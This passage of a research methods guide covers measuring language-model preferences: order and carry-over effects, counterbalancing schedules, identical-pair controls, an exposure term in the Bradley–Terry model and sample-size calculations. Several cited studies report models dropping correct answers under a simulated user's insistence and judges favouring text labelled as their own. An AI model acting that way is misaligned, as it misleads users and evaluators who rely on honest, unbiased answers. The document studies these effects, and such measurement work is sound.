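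As a compromise, Xie and Alanwar also shuffled each batch into nine different orders and took the majority verdict on each item. This still left 52% to 60% of the changed verdicts. Shuffling cannot remove the effect of which items share the prompt. That effect made up only 11% to 22% of the differences between ways of batching the items, but in their model the number of changed verdicts grows with the square root of the variance that the context adds. Removing 80% of that variance would therefore still leave √0.2, or about 45%, of the changed verdicts.

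Neither a fresh context nor repeated calls remove position bias. Qwen 3 8B repeated its own verdicts the most reliably of the 16 judge models in *Reliability without Validity* (2026), but it was also among the most biased by position.

The remedy is to run both orders equally often, which doubles the number of calls. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, did this with five judge models and recorded a tie whenever the two verdicts disagreed. On a general set of questions, this raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with human raters from 63.5% to 68.2%. On a set of deliberately tricky pairs in which one answer was clearly better, it cut GPT-4o's agreement from 73% to 62%, because some correct verdicts turned into ties. Researchers testing preferences can avoid this loss by recording both verdicts separately.

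Keeping the answers from both orders also shows when a model is choosing only by letter. Won and colleagues found that DeepSeek V4 Flash favoured the same letter in both orders on all 18 of their dilemmas when a program limited its output, but on only 22% of them when it could reason first.

Labels and wording can bias a choice too. To address these biases as well as order effects, the procedure in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) presents each pair equally often in both orders, labels the options with randomly drawn letters, uses four versions of the instructions and samples each comparison several times.

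### When the history is part of the question

One objection is that a fresh context is an unusual condition for a model at work. An agent may handle dozens of tasks in one conversation, and a developer can learn little from its early choices about which tasks it will avoid later.

Psychologists have had a similar argument about testing people. Greenwald (1976) pointed out that giving each subject a single treatment does not remove context. A research-methods text from Crump Lab describes Michael Birnbaum's view that a lack of context can mislead more than context does. In Birnbaum's best-known demonstration, one group rated how large the number 9 is, another rated 221, and 9 received the higher average. People presumably compared 9 with other single digits and 221 with other three-digit numbers.

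Ratings that a model gives in separate calls may not be comparable, because the model could judge each item by a different standard. A paired comparison in a fresh context largely avoids this problem, since both options are in the same prompt.

The objection about long conversations is a sound reason to measure preferences in them as well as in fresh contexts. Suppose a model chooses coding over letter-writing 70% of the time in fresh contexts and 50% of the time after twenty coding tasks. These results should be reported separately, because their 60% average describes the model in neither condition. The 70% figure measures its preference without a recent history, the 50% figure predicts its behaviour late in a session, and the 20-point difference is the effect of that particular history. Ho and Min (2025) draw the same distinction for experiments on people in *Causal Inference in Counterbalanced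 Within-Subjects Designs*. They accept that the effect of a whole sequence can be worth estimating, but treat it as a different quantity from the effect of a single treatment.

With a model, unlike with a person, a researcher can also save a conversation and start every test trial from its own copy, so that all the trials have the same history but none can influence another. *AMEL* did this. Results from one history may not hold for another, so the researcher needs to test several histories.

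### When trials have to share a context

Human raters remember what they have judged, and some products keep a memory that the tester cannot clear. When a reset is impossible, the tester has to arrange the trials so that carry-over affects all the items alike.

The most basic step is to give both items the same exposure before the test. In the earlier example, five exposures to picture A alone made B seem more attractive. If the infant had also seen B five times, each picture would have drawn 3.3 seconds of looking, and the false preference would not have appeared. This works only if the infant habituates to both pictures at the same rate. If each exposure multiplied the response to B by 0.9 instead of 0.8, B would still draw 5.9 seconds after five exposures and get 64% of the total looking time.

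Exposure to both options can also help reveal a preference. Varracchio, Paci and colleagues (2025), in *Habituation with apparatus and group testing improves assessment of fish preferences*, put 24 young guppies one at a time into a tank with plants at one end and nothing at the other. The end with the plants alternated between tanks. Half an hour later, the fish showed no preference for the plants (50%). After five days in the tank, the figure was 64%. Varracchio and colleagues had expected familiar surroundings to reduce stress and let the preference show. But the fish were only four days old when they entered the tank, and the experiment had no comparison group of older fish new to the tank, so growing up could also explain the change.

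Human raters can get used to a test through practice trials with items that do not appear later. With a model, practice trials stay in the conversation and may shift its later answers, so every test conversation should begin with the same practice trials.

Random order prevents the tester from systematically favouring one item, but a short random sequence can still be lopsided. If A and B each appear five times in random order, the first three trials have a one-in-six chance of all showing the same item. Block randomisation prevents this because, as Texas State University's *Experimental Research* explains, every condition occurs once before any is repeated.

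Randomised blocks spread habituation across the items but do not prevent it. In *Measuring vision using innate behaviours in mice*, Storchi, Rodgers and colleagues (2019) showed 12 mice flashes of three strengths in randomised blocks. The mice changed speed less at the sixth and seventh repeats of the brightest flash than at the first two. The decline only just reached statistical significance and did not appear in a second measure, which counted how often the mice changed their behaviour.

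Storchi and colleagues also tested the alternative of starting with the pattern that mice were least likely to detect, so that the animals were still fresh when they saw it. This order makes sense for finding the limits of eyesight, but in a preference test it would give one item an advantage.

Interleaving, or mixing the items instead of finishing one before starting the next, protects against a gradual decline in responses over the session. Suppose A and B are equally appealing, the first trial draws a response of 10, and the response falls by 0.5 with each further trial, whichever item appears.

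| Order of trials | Average for A | Average for B |
|---|---|---|
| AAAABBBB | 9.25 | 7.25 |
| ABABABAB | 8.50 | 8.00 |
| ABBAABBA | 8.25 | 8.25 |

The last order cancels the decline exactly only because the decline is steady. If the response dropped steeply at first and then levelled off, A would still gain from coming first, so half the sessions should begin with B. When a judge model has to assess several items in one conversation, *AMEL* similarly advises mixing items likely to get a "yes" with items likely to get a "no", but warns that some drift will remain.

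Filler trials, which put unrelated items between the test items, are harder to recommend for models than for animals. A filler gives an animal time to recover and may cause dishabituation, but for a model it mainly adds text while the earlier trial stays in the context. A tester who still wants fillers, perhaps to make the purpose of the test less obvious, should use factual questions, which disturbed the answers in *AMEL* much less than further judgements did.

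### A schedule in which every item follows every other

With more than two items, random ordering can place one item after a particularly influential neighbour too often. A Williams square prevents this. A four-item square has four sequences, each of which needs a separate conversation or human rater.

| Sequence | Trial 1 | Trial 2 | Trial 3 | Trial 4 | Which item follows which |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
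| ABDC | A | B | D | C | A→B, B→D, D→C |
| BCAD | B | C | A | D | B→C, C→A, A→D |
| CDBA | C | D | B | A | C→D, D→B, B→A |
| DACB | D | A | C | B | D→A, A→C, C→B |

With four items, there are 12 ways for one item to directly follow another, and the last column contains each exactly once. Each item also appears once in every position. *Experimental Designs Balanced for the Estimation of Residual Effects of Treatments* (Williams, 1949) shows how to build such schedules. A schedule needs as many sequences as items if the number of items is even, and twice as many if it is odd.

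Penn State's *Definitions with a Crossover Design* contrasts a Williams square with the simpler ABCD, BCDA, CDAB, DABC, which also puts every item once in every position. In the simpler square, B follows A three times and never follows C or D. Suppose each item would draw a response of 10, but A lowers the response to the next item by 40%. In the simpler square, B then averages 7 and the others average 10. In the Williams square, B, C and D each follow A once, so each averages 9. The comparison among those three is fair, but A still averages 10 because it never follows itself.

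A Williams square balances only the item immediately before each trial. Penn State justifies this by noting that if the previous treatment has a negligible influence, earlier ones usually do too. That is reasonable when influence fades with time, but a transformer can draw on a trial from ten turns ago as easily as on the last one. The four-item square offers some protection against the influence of earlier trials because its sequences come in mirror-image pairs (ABDC and CDBA, BCAD and DACB), so each item comes somewhere before each other item in exactly half of them.

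Williams also described schedules that balance every earlier position separately. They require n(n − 1) sequences for n items, or 12 for four items. The method works when n is a prime or a power of a prime.

### Equal orders with unequal carry-over

Counterbalancing can fail even with two items. Suppose A and B would each draw a response of 10 on their own. A is a long, demanding text that lowers the next response by 40%, while B lowers it by 10%. The tester uses both orders equally often.

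| Order | Response to A | Response to B |
|---|---|---|
| A first | 10 | 6 |
| B first | 9 | 10 |
| Average | 9.5 | 8 |

A seems better by 1.5 points because B's score drops more when B follows A than A's does when A follows B. More trials would make the estimate of this false preference more precise but no smaller. Only the first trials, with 10 for each item, give the right answer.

Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, prove the general rule for two trials:

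difference in the averages = true difference + half the gap in carry-over.

Here A lowers the response to B by 4 points, and B lowers the response to A by 1 point. Half of that 3-point difference is the 1.5 in the table. Carry-over does not bias the comparison when it is equal in both directions. If each item lowered the next response by 25%, both would average 8.75.

Ho and Min illustrate the danger with an invented trial of an opioid for back pain, in which patients who switch from the drug to a placebo suffer severe withdrawal. The withdrawal pain falls in the placebo period, so the averages would make the drug look more effective than it is. Ho and Min get the direction of this error wrong when they have regulators conclude that the drug increases pain.

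Using only the first trials removes the bias but wastes data. Liu and Zhang reanalysed a survey experiment in which 453 people each answered two versions of a question. The standard error was 0.033 with both answers and 0.070 with the first answer alone, so an analysis of first answers would need about 4.5 times as many people to be equally precise. That is a serious drawback with human raters, but with a model each call in a fresh context is a first trial, and the researcher can make as many as the budget allows. Testing for unequal carry-over before deciding which trials to use is risky, since Liu and Zhang show that such tests often miss it.

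Another option is to let each item follow itself as well as the other. Penn State gives a two-item schedule with the sequences ABBA, BAAB, AABB and BBAA. With the carry-over from the table above, A and B now both average 8.1, so the false preference disappears. This assumes that A lowers the response to a second A as much as it lowers the response to B, but habituation is usually more specific. If each item lowered only the response to its own repeats, by the same 40% and 10%, A would average 8.5 and B 9.6, while the plain AB and BA orders would correctly give 10 for both. The right schedule therefore depends on the kind of carry-over, which the tester seldom knows in advance.

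### Why a rest does nothing for a model

In experiments on animals and people, researchers often leave a gap between trials, called a washout period in medicine, so that the influence of one trial can fade before the next. Ho and Min note that choosing its length requires knowing, for example, how fast the body clears a drug, and that some changes outlast any gap. For example, a patient who took up exercise during the first treatment may still be exercising during the second.

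A wait between calls does not by itself affect a language model. If a conversation resumes after a week, the model processes the same text with the same weights as it would after a second.

A model's equivalent of a rest is a reset, which means starting a new conversation and restoring any saved notes and files to their original state. A reset works immediately, so experimenters don't have to guess how long it should last. Telling the model to disregard the earlier trials is a poor substitute because their text stays in the context.

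### Identical pairs

All these arrangements depend on assumptions about carry-over, so a test also needs a control that shows what results the procedure produces when there is nothing to prefer. Food researchers use a "placebo" pair, in which they serve the same product twice and ask people which sample they like better.

Most people name a favourite even when the items are identical. In *Paired preference tests using placebo pairs and different response options* (2008), Kim, Lee and colleagues served identical pairs of potato chips, orange juices and cookies and allowed "no preference" as an answer, but a majority still reported a preference. In *Investigating preference and discrimination via tetradic preference testing* (2018), Lam, King and colleagues gave 90 people chips and fruit drinks in three types of test, one of which included an identical pair. Fewer than 30% chose "no preference"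 in any of the three.

The question itself seems to be largely responsible for false preferences, because asking people which sample they prefer suggests that they should prefer one. According to Xia, Rivera-Quintero and colleagues (2014), in *Paired Preference Tests with Reversed Hidden Demand Characteristics*, researchers who exclude everyone with a false preference often keep only 20% to 35% of their sample. When they reworded the instructions and questions to reverse this pressure, they kept 80% to 90%. The new wording might also discourage people from reporting weak but real preferences.

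*Paired Preference Tests* (Sung, Lee and colleagues, 2011) describes excluding such people as one use of identical pairs. The other use keeps everyone and treats their answers to the identical pair as a baseline. The invented figures below show how to read three possible results, assuming enough tasters to rule out chance.

| Pair | Prefer A | No preference | Prefer B | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
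| Identical pair | 35% | 30% | 35% | Baseline |
| Different products, result 1 | 35% | 30% | 35% | No evidence of any preference |
| Different products, result 2 | 50% | 30% | 20% | An overall preference for A |
| Different products, result 3 | 45% | 10% | 45% | Two groups with opposite tastes |

Without the baseline, the first result would suggest that 70% of people cared which product they got. Christensen, Ennis and colleagues caution in *Paired preference data with a no-preference option* (2014) that the baseline can vary between product categories. They also found that one proposed test finds too many differences unless the baseline comes from a very large sample.

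Judge models do much better than tasters on identical pairs when they may declare a tie. Soumik gave five models 50 pairs of identical answers. For each model, the shares of verdicts for the first and second answers differed by at most 4 percentage points, or two pairs. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) ran 1,200 such comparisons with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 400 with DeepSeek V4 Flash, and all of them ended in ties.

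A clean result with exact copies provides limited reassurance, because a model can easily notice that two texts match word for word. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, order mattered once the answers differed in presentation. GPT-5.5 also chose an answer with added citations over one with the same substance and no citations 86% of the time. A control should therefore include near-identical pairs, such as a text and a light paraphrase, as well as exact copies.

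Allowing ties can hide weak preferences. When Zhao and colleagues told judges more and more strictly to ignore citations, the judges also began to declare ties between answers that human annotators had clearly told apart. Some models readily choose ties even without such instructions. Mahajan and colleagues found that Gemma 3 4B answered "equal preference" about 70% of the time when it could. But forced choices hide indifference, so it is worth running the test both with and without ties.

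To build the control for a model, the researcher puts the same text into a prompt twice, under two labels, and asks the usual question. The labels have to be meaningless, such as random letters redrawn for every call, because a label that names a source can bias the model's judgment. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), ten models rated sets of story ideas on a seven-point scale. Sets scored 0.29 to 0.57 points higher when labelled as the rating model's own than when credited to another language model, regardless of who had produced them. Brand names can have larger effects. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), Gemini's preference for text labelled as Claude's rose from 11% to 51% when the labels were false.

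If the real trials share a conversation, the pairs with identical options should appear at the same points in it. Suppose the model has chosen label K in several earlier trials and then picks K over M, although both labels stand for the same text. The content cannot explain that choice, so it must come from the label, the position, the earlier answers or chance.

However, the control cannot detect habituation to the text itself, because both copies are equally familiar and any loss of interest affects them equally. Detecting habituation requires two different items, one of them chosen at random to be repeated, and a statistical estimate of the effect.

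### A checklist for 20 items

Twenty items form 190 pairs. The main test presents each pair in both orders and four wordings, with two calls for each combination, which makes 3,040 calls (190 × 2 × 4 × 2). Each item appears in 304 of them, so its share of wins has a standard error of at most 2.9 percentage points from random sampling.

If the trials have to share a context and the items are rated one at a time, a Williams square can set their order. For 20 items, it has 20 sequences of 20 trials, or 400 ratings. The function described in R Documentation's *Construction of Williams Designs* generates it. A square for the 190 pairs would need 36,100 trials, so randomised blocks are the better choice for pairs that share a context.

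The full plan with fresh contexts takes 5,660 calls.

| Part of the study | What to do | Calls |
|---|---|---|
| Main trials | Run all 190 pairs with a forced choice, in four wordings, twice each in both orders | 3,040 |
| Contexts | Start every call fresh, with memory off; save the full prompt, the settings and the name of the model that answered | None extra |
| Order and labels | Run the calls in random order and draw new label letters each time; report how often the choice follows the position or the letter | None extra |
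| Identical pairs | Pair each item with itself under two labels, 16 times; add paraphrased pairs if the budget allows | 320 |
| Neutral answers | Repeat each pair once in both orders, and each identical pair once, with "no preference" allowed | 400 |
| Long conversations | Save five typical conversations and run each pair once in both orders from a new copy of each; report these results separately | 1,900 |

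## Testing for an exposure effect and estimating its size

To test whether repetition changes a model's choices, a researcher has to create the repetition deliberately. The most direct way is to keep the final question the same and vary only the context before it. If the choices then differ by more than chance, the earlier context caused the difference.

### Four histories and one final question

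Suppose a researcher ends each trial by asking a model to choose between explaining magnets and recommending a restaurant. The researcher writes four histories and starts each trial from a new copy of one of them.

| Branch | What comes before the final question |
|---|---|
| No history | Nothing |
| Unrelated history | Ten exchanges about other tasks |
| One exposure | Nine exchanges about other tasks, then one about the magnet task |
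| Ten exposures | Ten exchanges about the magnet task |

The histories in the last three branches should have the same number of tokens. Comparing the first two branches shows the effect of a conversation by itself, and comparing the second with the fourth shows the added effect of the magnet task. Comparing the third branch, which has one exposure, with the fourth shows whether repetition matters beyond a single mention. The magnet task comes last in the third branch, so it is as recent there as in the fourth.

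In the earlier exchanges, the user can describe a task and the assistant can acknowledge it in a fixed sentence. These exchanges should not contain choices, since the model might copy them. The restaurant task should replace the magnet task in half the trials with exposures. Every branch should present the final options in both orders.

In *Knowledge After Collapse*, Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026) built similar branches to study false answers. A model first answered a factual question correctly, then a simulated user insisted on a wrong answer until the model accepted it. Dutta and colleagues saved the conversation at that point and asked the question again after four versions of the history. They used the same final prompt each time, telling the model to answer from its own knowledge and disregard earlier claims. The table shows the number of correct answers.

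| History before the final prompt | Llama 3.2 3B (46 cases) | Qwen 3.5 4B (31 cases) | DeepSeek-R1 8B (34 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41 | 29 | 32 |
| The question and a neutral acknowledgement | 42 | 30 | 33 |
| The question and the model's correct answer | 32 | 31 | 34 |
| The full conversation, with the user's pressure | 16 | 27 | 30 |

Llama gave 26 fewer correct answers after the full conversation than after the neutral exchange. Having seen the question before cannot explain this drop, because the neutral exchange also contained the question. Length might explain part of it, since the neutral exchange was much shorter. Testing with an unrelated history of equal length would have shown whether it did. Qwen and DeepSeek each gave three fewer correct answers in the same comparison, which was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

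Llama also did worse after seeing its own correct answer than after no history (32 against 41), though this difference was not significant after the correction either. If the difference is real, the final prompt may have caused it, because a model told to disregard earlier claims might disregard its own correct answer. The same final prompt can therefore mean different things after different histories, so it should not refer to the history.

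Dutta and colleagues' other results show why the branches have to differ only in the history. In their main experiment, Llama was correct in 24 of 300 cases with the history and 267 of 300 without it, but the final wording also differed, so the history may not account for the whole gap. They also ran the full-history branch for the 46 cases twice, at different times and with slightly different software settings. Llama was correct 7 times in the first run and 16 times in the second. Running all the branches in the same period, in random order, keeps such changes from looking like an effect of the history.

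The 46 cases include only questions on which Llama had already given in to the user, so they are weak evidence of how often a history would sway it in general. A preference study would have the same problem if it used only pairs on which the model had changed its choice in a pilot.

### Adapting the tests for habituation

If the magnet task loses appeal after ten exposures, researchers can use methods from animal experiments to test whether the loss is habituation.

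A honey bee extends its proboscis, or tongue, when sugar water touches its antennae. In *Pheromones modulate reward responsiveness and non-associative learning in honey bees* (2017), Baracchi, Devaud and colleagues touched bees' antennae with a 10% sugar solution 30 times, at ten-second intervals, and the bees responded less and less often. One touch with a 50% solution brought the response back. When the bees got the 10% solution again ten seconds later, they still responded more than at the end of the 30 touches.

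The last result, the recovery of the response to the 10% solution, is the most informative. Bees respond more to stronger sugar anyway, so their response to the 50% solution does not show much by itself. The recovery is evidence against fatigue, as it was for the students and their tones, though the extra rest leaves the same small doubt. It also counts against sensory adaptation, because a sense organ made less sensitive by weak sugar should not become more sensitive after strong sugar.

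A language model's answers may get worse as a conversation grows longer, whatever the conversation is about. This general decline is the equivalent of fatigue in bees, and similar tests can rule it out. Lloyd and colleagues turned all ten characteristics of habituation into predictions about animals that work for rewards. Four of these predictions are easy to adapt to a model.

The first test varies the number of exposures, for example 0, 1, 3, 10 and 30, in conversations of equal length. If habituation occurs, the magnet task's share of choices should fall and then level off.

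The second test offers two new tasks after ten exposures to the magnet task. If the model has habituated to magnets, it should choose between the new tasks as it does after an unrelated history. The researcher can also offer a similar task, such as explaining batteries, to measure how far the habituation spreads.

To test for dishabituation, the researcher inserts one striking task, such as writing a ghost story, between the ten exposures and the final question. In the control, a dull exchange of the same length replaces the striking task. If dishabituation occurs, the model should choose the magnet task more often after the ghost story than after the dull exchange.

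The remaining test is recovery, which differs between models and animals. Smart and colleagues distinguish systems that recover when the stimulus stops from systems that recover only after further treatment. One nickel-oxide device responded less and less to pulses of hydrogen and needed a pulse of ozone to restore its response. Resetting a model's conversation is a treatment, like the ozone pulse. The closest equivalent to a rest from the stimulus is a series of unrelated turns in the same conversation.

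Dutta and colleagues' data suggest that neutral exchanges sometimes help. After mild disagreement from the user, Llama answered 24 of 47 questions correctly when asked immediately and 33 of 47 when asked after five neutral exchanges. But after a different set of messages, the figures were 1 of 70 and 4 of 70, which is not a significant change.

A reset also has to remove the text. Shnaidman (2026), in *Reset Is Not Recovery*, had a simulated user press seven open models to accept wrong answers on two sets of 500 questions, then tried several ways to undo the effect. Shnaidman measured what remained as

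remaining effect = probability of the wrong answer after the repair − its probability in a clean context.

Retracting the claim, adding a system instruction and asking the model to check its answer each restored clean behaviour in only two or three of the 14 combinations of model and question set. Deleting the history restored it in all 14. This is expected, because the deletion leaves almost the same prompt as the clean context, but it confirms that the effect came from the text. When Shnaidman deleted the user's messages a few at a time, behaviour improved gradually and returned to normal only once they were all gone.

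An exposure effect can distort a preference test even if it lacks some features of habituation. González, Sánchez and de Brugada (2021), in *Habituation as an underlying mechanism for Sensory Specific Satiety*, let rats drink one flavoured solution for 20 minutes and then offered them that solution and another one. The rats drank more of the other, both immediately and two hours later. A salty drink between the two stages did not restore their appetite for the first flavour, although it should have if dishabituation had occurred. González and colleagues therefore doubt that this is a typical case of habituation. The first exposure would still have misled an experimenter who wanted to know which flavour the rats liked.

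### Four explanations for a change in choices

Besides habituation and general decline, two other possibilities from earlier sections could explain a change. The model might copy its earlier answers, or it might take a repeated question as a request for a different answer. The table shows what each explanation predicts for a repeated item, A.

| Test | Habituation | Copying | Request for variety | General decline |
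|---|---|---|---|---|
| More exposures to A, same total length | A's share falls, then levels off | A's share rises if the model chose it before | A's share falls, especially if the model chose it before | No further change |
| Unrelated history of the same length | No change | No change | No change | Choices become less consistent |
| Two new items after many exposures to A | No change | No change, unless the model copies a letter | No change | Choices become less consistent |
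| A after one striking, different item | A's share partly recovers | Little change | A's share may recover, since the history now contains some variety | No recovery |
| Earlier answers blanked out | The fall remains | The rise disappears | The fall weakens, because the model cannot see which answers to avoid | The decline remains |
| A statement that repetition is not a request for variety | The fall remains | The rise remains | The fall disappears | The decline remains |
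| A new conversation | Normal choices | Normal choices | Normal choices | Normal choices |

A reset is weak evidence for habituation. It confirms that the history mattered, but all four explanations predict the same result, as the last row shows.

Habituation and a request for variety are the hardest explanations to separate, because both reduce A's share and both may produce a recovery after a different item. Histories without choices help, since they give the model no earlier answer to move away from. But a model could still infer from ten mentions of magnets that the user has had enough of them. The statement in the sixth row addresses this if the model follows it. The researcher should add it to every branch, including the one with no history, in case it changes the choices by itself.

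### An exposure term in the Bradley–Terry model

The branches show whether exposure matters. To estimate how much, and to correct a set of preference scores for it, a researcher can add a term to the Bradley–Terry model. The model is easiest to extend in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of choosing an option divided by the chance of not choosing it:

log-odds of choosing i over j = (liking for i − liking for j) + position term + g × (earlier exposures to i − earlier exposures to j).

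Liking here is the logarithm of an option's strength. The position term is positive when i is in the favoured place and negative otherwise. The number g is the effect of one extra exposure, which is positive if repetition makes an item more attractive and negative if it makes the item less so.

Suppose a model likes two items equally, position has no effect, g is −0.3 and one item has appeared three more times than the other. The log-odds of choosing the familiar item are 3 × −0.3, or −0.9, and its chance of being chosen is

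e^−0.9 / (1 + e^−0.9) = 0.29.

Three extra exposures thus lower the rate at which a model with no preference chooses the familiar item from 50% to 29%. They would also hide a real preference of the same size, since a model that would choose that item 71% of the time at equal exposure would choose it only half the time after three extra exposures.

The formula cannot separate liking from exposure if one item always had more exposures. Suppose A always appears three more times than B, and the model chooses A 29% of the time. All three of these explanations fit perfectly:

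| Liking for A − liking for B | g | Predicted share for A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.3 | 29% |
| −0.9 | 0 | 29% |
| +0.9 | −0.6 | 29% |

The data determine only the sum of the difference in liking and 3g, so the model may like A, dislike A or be indifferent. More trials would measure the 29% more precisely but wouldn't show which of the three is true.

The remedy is to repeat A in half the conversations and B in the other half. Suppose the model chooses A 40% of the time when A has three extra exposures and 70% of the time when B has them. The log-odds of choosing A are −0.41 and +0.85. Their average, 0.22, is the difference in liking, so the model would choose A about 55% of the time at equal exposure. The first minus the second is 6g, where g is the change in log-odds per extra exposure, so g is about −0.21.

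If the earlier trials contain the model's own choices, the analysis can include another term for how often the model has already chosen each item. This term is hard to interpret because a model more often chooses items it likes, so a large effect could reflect either copying or liking. Researchers can separate the two by supplying the earlier answers themselves, as *AMEL* did, and deciding which item each answer favours.

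The formula also assumes that every exposure has the same effect. With g at −0.3, 20 extra exposures would reduce an option's chance of being chosen from 50% to 0.2%, which is implausible if the effect levels off. Estimating a separate shift for 1, 3 and 10 exposures is safer, with a single g used only if the shifts lie roughly on a line.

### Huber and Holbrook's jazz recordings

Marketing researchers used a similar model long before language models existed. Huber and Holbrook (1982), in *Estimating Temporal Trends in Preferences Measured by Graded Paired Comparisons*, had 32 people listen to pairs drawn from 16 recordings of jazz saxophone. Each person made 128 comparisons over about four hours, saying which recording they preferred and how strongly, on a scale from 0 to 5. For recording i played before recording j, the model was

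strength of preference for i = order bias + (value of i − value of j) + (trend of i − trend of j) × time.

A recording's value is how much a listener likes it at the start, and its trend is how fast that liking changes. Listeners favoured the second recording of a pair by an average of 0.16 to 0.40 points, depending on their musical background. This order bias explained 2% to 4% of the variation in the answers, while differences in value explained about 45% and trends at most about 7%. Trends were most common among people with musical training who knew little jazz. In that group, 15% of the individual trends were statistically significant, compared with 9% in the others and the 5% expected by chance.

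Huber and Holbrook divided the session into eight rounds and played each recording twice per round, so all 16 had nearly the same exposure at any time. This keeps unequal exposure from distorting the estimated values, but it makes an effect shared by all the recordings undetectable with their model. If listeners tired of every recording at the same rate, the differences between recordings would stay the same and every trend would be zero. Huber and Holbrook note that their method measures only relative values and trends, with both set to zero for one reference recording.

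A test for g needs deliberately unequal exposure, with the more exposed item chosen at random, whereas good preference scores need equal exposure. A researcher who wants both the scores and an estimate of g should therefore run two sets of trials.

### How many choices the test needs

Suppose the researcher wants to detect a shift from 50% to 60% in how often a model chooses an item. The usual standards are a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real shift, known as 80% power. The number of choices needed in each condition is approximately

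n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two percentages written as fractions. This gives 384, and a common variant of the formula gives 388, so about 390 choices per condition are enough. Detecting a shift from 50% to 55% takes about 1,560, because halving the effect roughly quadruples the number.

These have to be independent choices, and repeated calls about one pair add less information than new pairs do, as the earlier standard-error formula showed. At temperature zero, repeated calls may add nothing at all. Dutta and colleagues sent 276 requests three times each at that setting, and every set of three outputs was identical. A standard correction is

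effective number = number of observations / [1 + (observations per item − 1) × ρ],

where ρ is the correlation between observations of the same item.

*AMEL* shows how much clustering matters. Its 8,387 observations cover only 63 items, about 133 per item, and observations of the same item have a correlation of 0.066. Adjusting for this means dividing the number of observations by about 9.7, and Temkit puts the effective number at about 870. For the comments, an ordinary test gave a p-value below 0.0000001, but the 95% interval included zero when Temkit allowed for the clustering by resampling whole items.

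For a conclusion about models in general, even an effective number of 870 observations may be too high, because the observations also cluster by model. The correlation within models is smaller (0.026), but each of the 12 models contributed about 700 observations, so the same formula gives a divisor of about 19 and an effective number of about 440. Temkit used the item figure because its correlation was larger, but the divisor also depends on cluster size.

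The correction also sets a minimum number of items. If ρ is 0.1, a study with 39 pairs can never give more information than 390 independent choices, however many calls the researcher makes. With 75 pairs, the researcher could reach 390 by making ten calls per pair, or 750 calls in each condition. With 43 pairs, it would take 100 calls per pair, or 4,300 calls in each condition.

Some repetition is still worthwhile. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recounts an example by Miller in which sampling more responses per question reduced the smallest detectable effect from 13.2% to 7.5%. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for testing which brands models recommend, calculates that five repeats of one question give a power of only 0.15 to 0.19 for detecting a large effect. But repeats cannot make up for too few items. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers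 Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) used 36 programming tasks and found a difference of 27.6 percentage points in one comparison. The result was inconclusive because the test could reliably detect only differences of 34.9 points or more.

If the provider reveals token probabilities, the researcher can directly read the model's probability of choosing each option, as Shnaidman did. One call per prompt is then enough, and almost all the remaining uncertainty comes from the choice of items and wordings.

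Simple formulas become unreliable when there are only a few clusters. *Powerful Switchback Experiments* (2026) notes that researchers then usually replace critical values such as 1.96 with larger ones. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026), which had only 12 clusters, instead simulated the experiment 1,000 times with an effect of known size and counted how often the analysis detected it. The same method suits the exposure test. The researcher simulates choices from the extended Bradley–Terry model, with a chosen g and some variation between pairs, and increases the number of pairs until the analysis detects g in 80% of the simulations. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, includes a formula and a simulation for simpler comparisons.

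### When an effect is too small to matter

A result that is not statistically significant does not show that exposure has no effect. Five hours after the first drink, González and colleagues' rats no longer showed a significant preference for the other flavour. But that group had only six rats, and the average difference was still 0.86 standard deviations, which is usually considered large. Qwen's three lost answers are similarly ambiguous, because the 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of 23 percentage points to no change.

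To conclude that an effect is negligible, the researcher first has to decide how large an effect would matter. They can then use an equivalence test to check whether the data rule out anything larger. In the usual version, the effect counts as negligible if its 90% confidence interval lies entirely within the chosen limits.

Suppose a model chooses an item 50% of the time after an unrelated history and 51% after ten exposures, with 390 independent choices in each condition. The 90% interval for the difference runs from −4.9 to +6.9 percentage points, so the researcher can rule out an effect of ten points but not one of five. If exposure had no effect, the researcher would need about 1,700 choices per condition for an 80% chance of ruling out a five-point effect.

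Dutta and colleagues faced the same limit. They compared histories that contained the model's own false answer with histories that presented that answer as an unverified quotation. With 167 pairs of results, they could rule out a difference of ten points but not a difference of 7.5 points.

How large an exposure effect can be ignored depends on the claim. An effect of five percentage points would not change which task a model prefers if it chooses coding over letter-writing 70% of the time, but could reverse the result if it chooses coding 53% of the time. Researchers should set the limit before seeing the data, because afterwards they could easily choose one that fits the interval they found. For example, Shnaidman's strict standard for a restored model allowed the average probability of the wrong answer to differ from its value in the clean context by at most 2.5 percentage points, and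 accuracy to fall by at most one point.

Exposure can also have large effects on individual items even when its average effect is negligible. If ten exposures raise the share of half the items by ten points and lower the share of the other half by ten, the average change is zero but the ranking may be badly wrong. The researcher should therefore let g vary between items and report how much it varies.

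The conclusion also applies only to the amount of exposure tested. In the experiments with repeated assertions, some answers changed only after many copies. If a researcher wants to defend a result from a conversation in which an item appears 38 times, a test with ten exposures is too short.
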